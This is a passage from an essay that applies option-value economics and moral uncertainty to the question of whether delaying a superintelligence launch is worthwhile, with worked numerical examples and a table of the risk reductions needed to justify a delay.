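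The best reply to Barnett is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. A later Congress can repeal even a law that was meant to be permanent. One of the bill's supporters, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a much weaker claim than saying it would be positive forever. This reply relies on the value of keeping choices open, so it would fail if the ban created a regime that nobody could remove. Barnett imagined a world government so stable that after some centuries its citizens saw a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable.

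Permanent abandonment seems much less likely than a ban that lasts a few decades. Suppose Barnett was right that there is a 10 to 50 percent chance of a long ban with no fixed end, and that one in 20 such bans would last forever. The chance of permanent abandonment would then be between 0.5 and 2.5 percent. If launch risk is 20 percent, a pause would have to lower it by between 0.4 and 2 percentage points to make up for that chance. For the long-term future, the risk of a permanent ban is therefore a good reason to reject a pause that does little for safety, but not one that halves launch risk. The other 19 in 20 bans are a greater danger to people who are already old, because a repeal in 2080 would come too late for them.

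## Choosing when both delay and haste can be irreversible

Nobody knows how dangerous launching superintelligence would be, but people may know more in a few years. This is a separate reason to wait, because they could use that knowledge only if they had not already launched. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. But the lives lost by waiting cannot be recovered, and that loss may outweigh the option value.

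### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher first worked out the argument as it applies to wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) gives a simple version with two dates.

Suppose clearing a forest for a mine would bring a profit of 10 this year. Next year people will learn whether the forest is precious or ordinary, which are equally likely. If it is precious, having cleared it will cost them 40, and if it is ordinary, the mine will earn 60 that year. Clearing the forest now therefore brings an expected 10 this year and 10 next year, or 20 in total. Waiting gives up this year's 10, but people can then keep the forest if it is precious and build the mine if it is not, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is better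 even though the mine is expected to make money in both years. The option value of waiting is 20, the expected loss it avoids, so clearing the forest now would make sense only if this year's profit were more than 20.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a planned ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

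In the forest example, waiting costs only a year's profit. Many real decisions carry irreversible losses whether one acts or waits, and *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows that these losses favor opposite choices. Power stations can't recover the money they spend on equipment to cut pollution if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to delay a rule requiring the equipment. But pollution that stays in the air or water for decades is a reason to adopt the rule now.

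In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage. In ten years people will learn whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting is better by $87 million, because it may save them from spending $2 billion on a minor problem. But a fairly small change in how long the harm lasts can reverse this result. If the pollution disappears at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, acting now is better by $162 million.

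A pause in AI is like the costly policy, and deaths during the pause are like the money that the power stations can't recover. The main difference is that governments can end a pause but can't undo a launch, which favours pausing while people are unsure.

The first step also has to keep later choices open. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the effect as a tendency to favour the first step that leaves the most freedom later, which is not always the smallest step. If today's decision sets an upper limit on tomorrow's, doing more today preserves more freedom. A careful developer that pauses with a reckless rival close behind may lose the choice of how to launch.

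### When learning can change the decision

Suppose the risk that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe is either 5 or 45 percent, each equally likely, and a period of testing would reveal which. A successful launch is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Never launching is worth 0.8, because humanity could achieve most of what it wants without superintelligence.

Launching immediately is worth 0.75 on average, which is less than the 0.8 from never launching. Testing first is better than either, with an average of 0.875. If the risk turns out to be 5 percent, developers launch and get 0.95. If it is 45 percent, they never launch and get 0.8.

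If the testing period reduces the value of every outcome by the same share, testing is worthwhile as long as that share is below 8.6 percent. (The limit would be 14 percent if the only alternative were an immediate launch, but never launching is better than launching immediately.) If delay reduces only the value of a later launch, the limit rises to about 16 percent. This second assumption is probably closer to the truth for medical benefits, because if superintelligence is never launched, the delay deprives no one of its cures.

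Now suppose that never launching is worth only 0.03, roughly its value in Bostrom's simplest model, where people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching is then better whether the risk is 5 or 45 percent. The test can't change the decision, so even a person who is very unsure how dangerous a launch is has no reason to wait for the result.

Learning is valuable only if some possible result would lead people to act differently. In Pindyck's example, people who wait will adopt the policy if the damage proves to be high, however high it is. If the two possible damage figures are $0 and $40 a ton instead of $10 and $30, the gain from waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million, entirely because the lower figure has dropped.

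A test may also be too inaccurate to change the decision. When never launching is worth 0.8, people should launch only if they think the risk is below 20 percent. If their initial estimate is 25 percent and the test is right 80 percent of the time, a favourable result lowers the estimate to 13 percent, and the test is worthwhile if it uses up less than about 4 percent of the total value. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, a favourable result lowers the estimate to 21 percent. They wouldn't launch after either result, so they would be better off without the test.

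Developers can also respond to bad news by continuing safety work instead of giving up. Suppose that people would never abandon superintelligence, and that ten years of safety work would reduce a 45 percent risk to 10 percent and a 5 percent risk to 1 percent. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, a person alive today has a 75 percent chance of reaching the benefits if developers launch now, and a 74 percent chance if they wait ten years whatever the risk. The chance is 81 percent if they test for a year, then launch if the risk is 5 percent and otherwise continue safety work for the other nine years. The test is useful here because it changes the launch date. Tests have value for the same reason in Bostrom's own models, in which people rarely want to give up superintelligence altogether.

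### How fast a risky technology should spread

Most uses of AI spread gradually, so people can learn from the first users before everyone else follows. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly a new technology should spread. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, for instance by making disinformation or cyberattacks much easier. If it does, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

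In the main example, the chance that a disaster is on its way is initially 20 percent, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. The damage would be between one and five times the output of each industry affected, and half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent.

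The industries with the least to lose should switch first, but the formula implies that even they should wait about 18 years. All industries have switched after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the first industries should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

There are two reasons a better technology should take longer to spread everywhere. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste has the same structure. But if the damage in an industry would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt the technology there sooner.

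In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use, or letting less dangerous industries adopt it while banning it in the most dangerous ones until a disaster looks unlikely.

This is a good argument for introducing AI gradually in areas such as policing or power grids, but a weak one for delaying superintelligence by decades. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost in the first years of waiting, and nobody dies for lack of it. The example also has people learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying it in a few industries first. People would learn little about what happens when superintelligence is launched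 from forty years in which nobody launches it. And if the danger is that a single launch kills everyone, there may be no safe way to try it on a small scale.

A more recent model, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes both ways of learning. In the model, people learn about a technology partly by developing it, which is risky because development cannot be undone, and partly by letting time pass, which delays benefits they want soon. The paper proposes a limit on the speed of development that regulators raise or lower as they learn. Slowing down now leaves regulators able to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. Such a limit protects the public even when regulators don't know what companies have learned or how much risk those companies are willing to take.

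*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains why a cap on research can be safer than a tax. A company that pays the tax may continue as long as it remains slightly optimistic, but a cap would stop it regardless. Both papers leave open where the limit should be today, though *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026) suggests that AI may still be some way from needing one, because more powerful systems had not yet caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

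Gan shows how much customers can lose when a regulator has to choose a rule in advance without knowing how quickly safety work reduces risk. To allow for the possibility that safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the plan begins with a full year of safety work, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that the assumed figure was right, a shorter period of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4 percent. Research into how quickly safety work reduces risk could therefore make a pause safer and reduce customers' losses, by showing how long the pause needs to last.

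### What a year of delay has to achieve

Delay can also reduce the risk itself. The table gives estimates of how much a one-year delay would have to reduce launch risk, from a starting level of 20 percent, to be worthwhile.

| Whose interests count, and what future they expect | Reduction needed, in percentage points | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, on Bostrom's basic assumptions | 2 | 1 in 50 |
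| Rule of thumb from a forum debate | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Jones's planner, if AI brings fast growth and halves the death rate | 0.3 | 1 in 400 |
| All generations, with a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All generations, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion years | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All generations, with a 5% chance of lasting a billion years | 0.000002 | 1 in 50 million |
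| All generations, certain to last a billion years | 0.0000001 | 1 in a billion |
| All generations, losing galaxies at the rate Ord calculates | 0.00000002 | 1 in 5 billion |

(The last five rows would be about a fifth lower if they allowed for the chance that the launch fails.)

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 100 million. This gap comes entirely from different assumptions about whose interests count and how long the future will last, not from any disagreement about AI.

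The reduction in risk needed to justify waiting also depends on the starting risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, it is 2.3 percentage points if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.2 points at 50 percent and 0.4 points at 80 percent. It falls as the starting risk rises because more of the people who die during the wait would have died at the launch anyway. If AI would bring only faster growth, Jones's planner would delay a launch with a 20 percent risk even if waiting didn't reduce the risk, since growth alone doesn't justify so much.

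If a year of safety work reduces the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, the delay is worthwhile on every row, though only just on the first. If it reduces the risk by a hundredth, from 20 to 19.8 percent, launching now is better on the first four rows and waiting is better on the other five. If it does not reduce the risk at all, waiting is not better on any row.

Under the forum rule, AI development should slow down only if each year of delay reduces the risk of human extinction by more than one percentage point. One participant in the debate thought that ordinary values imply a threshold closer to 0.1 points, because people care more about their children's lives and about humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. An opponent put the figure nearer 1 point and, like Bostrom, pointed to what societies spend their money on. But the two disagreed more about whether safety research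 works, which can matter more than a tenfold disagreement about values. The first thought that a ten-year delay would probably be worthwhile even under the one-point rule, while the second doubted that a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

The lowest figures in the table also omit the risk of other catastrophes during the wait, because they count only lost time. Someone who cares about the distant future should worry much more about that risk than about the lost time. If a successful launch would end a background catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay has to reduce launch risk by about 0.08 percentage points to make up for it. At the superforecasters' much lower estimate of 0.001 percent a year, the required reduction is about 0.0008 percentage points.

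Even the lower of these figures is 40,000 times the reduction needed to make up for the lost galaxies. Including background risk shrinks the gap between the two moral views from a factor of 100 million to between about 25 and 2,500, and a small chance that the pause never ends would shrink it further. So the extreme figures correctly reflect how little lost time matters to the distant future, but they are a poor guide to how much a real pause would need to improve safety to be worthwhile.

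### Acting on more than one moral view

Many people find both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view partly convincing. If they simply followed whichever they thought more likely to be right, their decisions would seem too sensitive to small shifts in opinion. Someone who went from 49 to 51 percent confidence in the impersonal view would go from requiring a reduction of two percentage points to requiring almost none.

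An alternative is to weight each view by how likely it is to be right and add up the results. Suppose a year of life counts the same on both views, and humanity would last a billion years at its present size after a successful launch. Then about 700,000 times as much is at stake on the impersonal view, because a billion years is that many times as long as the 1,400 years people now alive could expect.

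In one hypothetical case, a ten-year delay reduces launch risk from 20 to 18 percent but lowers a living person's chance of reaching the benefits from 80 to 64 percent. Anyone who gives the impersonal view more than about a one in 90,000 chance of being right should still support the delay. If settlers might fill other galaxies, an even smaller chance would be enough.

Some people accept this result, since the future is that important on the impersonal view. Others think it lets a view prevail just because more is at stake according to that view. The method also needs a common scale to compare how much a living person matters on the person-affecting view with how much a possible person matters on the impersonal view, and neither view provides one.

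We can stop one view from dominating by giving both the same total stake, so that the difference between certain success and extinction counts equally on each. A person who finds the two views equally likely should then accept a one-year delay if it reduces launch risk by about one percentage point, which happens to match the forum rule. Someone with 90 percent confidence in the impersonal view should accept it for a reduction of 0.2 points. On the common scale, the evenly divided person would need a reduction of only about three millionths of a percentage point.

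Equalising the stakes produces moderate answers, but the choice of what to equalise is somewhat arbitrary. If we instead equalised the difference between launching now and launching in a year, we would be back to following a single view, always the more likely one.

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. In the moral parliament that Bostrom mentions, delegates for each view negotiate and vote, with more seats for the views that seem more likely to be right. The outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and developers will launch at once unless the delegates reach a deal. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, the person-affecting delegates would prefer to wait eight months and would accept at most about 16 months. If the alternative were a permanent ban, they would accept a 29-year wait, which would give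 someone alive today about a 48 percent chance of reaching the benefits.

Delegates can do better if they bargain over several policies at once. The impersonal side might accept a shorter pause in exchange for much more spending on safety research. The person-affecting side might accept a longer one if governments also sped up clinical trials and spent more on treating old people. They may not need to trade at first. In the earlier example of a 15-month pause to study a finished system, launch risk falls so quickly that a living person's chance of reaching the benefits rises from 80 to 86 percent. Both sides would vote for that pause and disagree only about whether to extend it.
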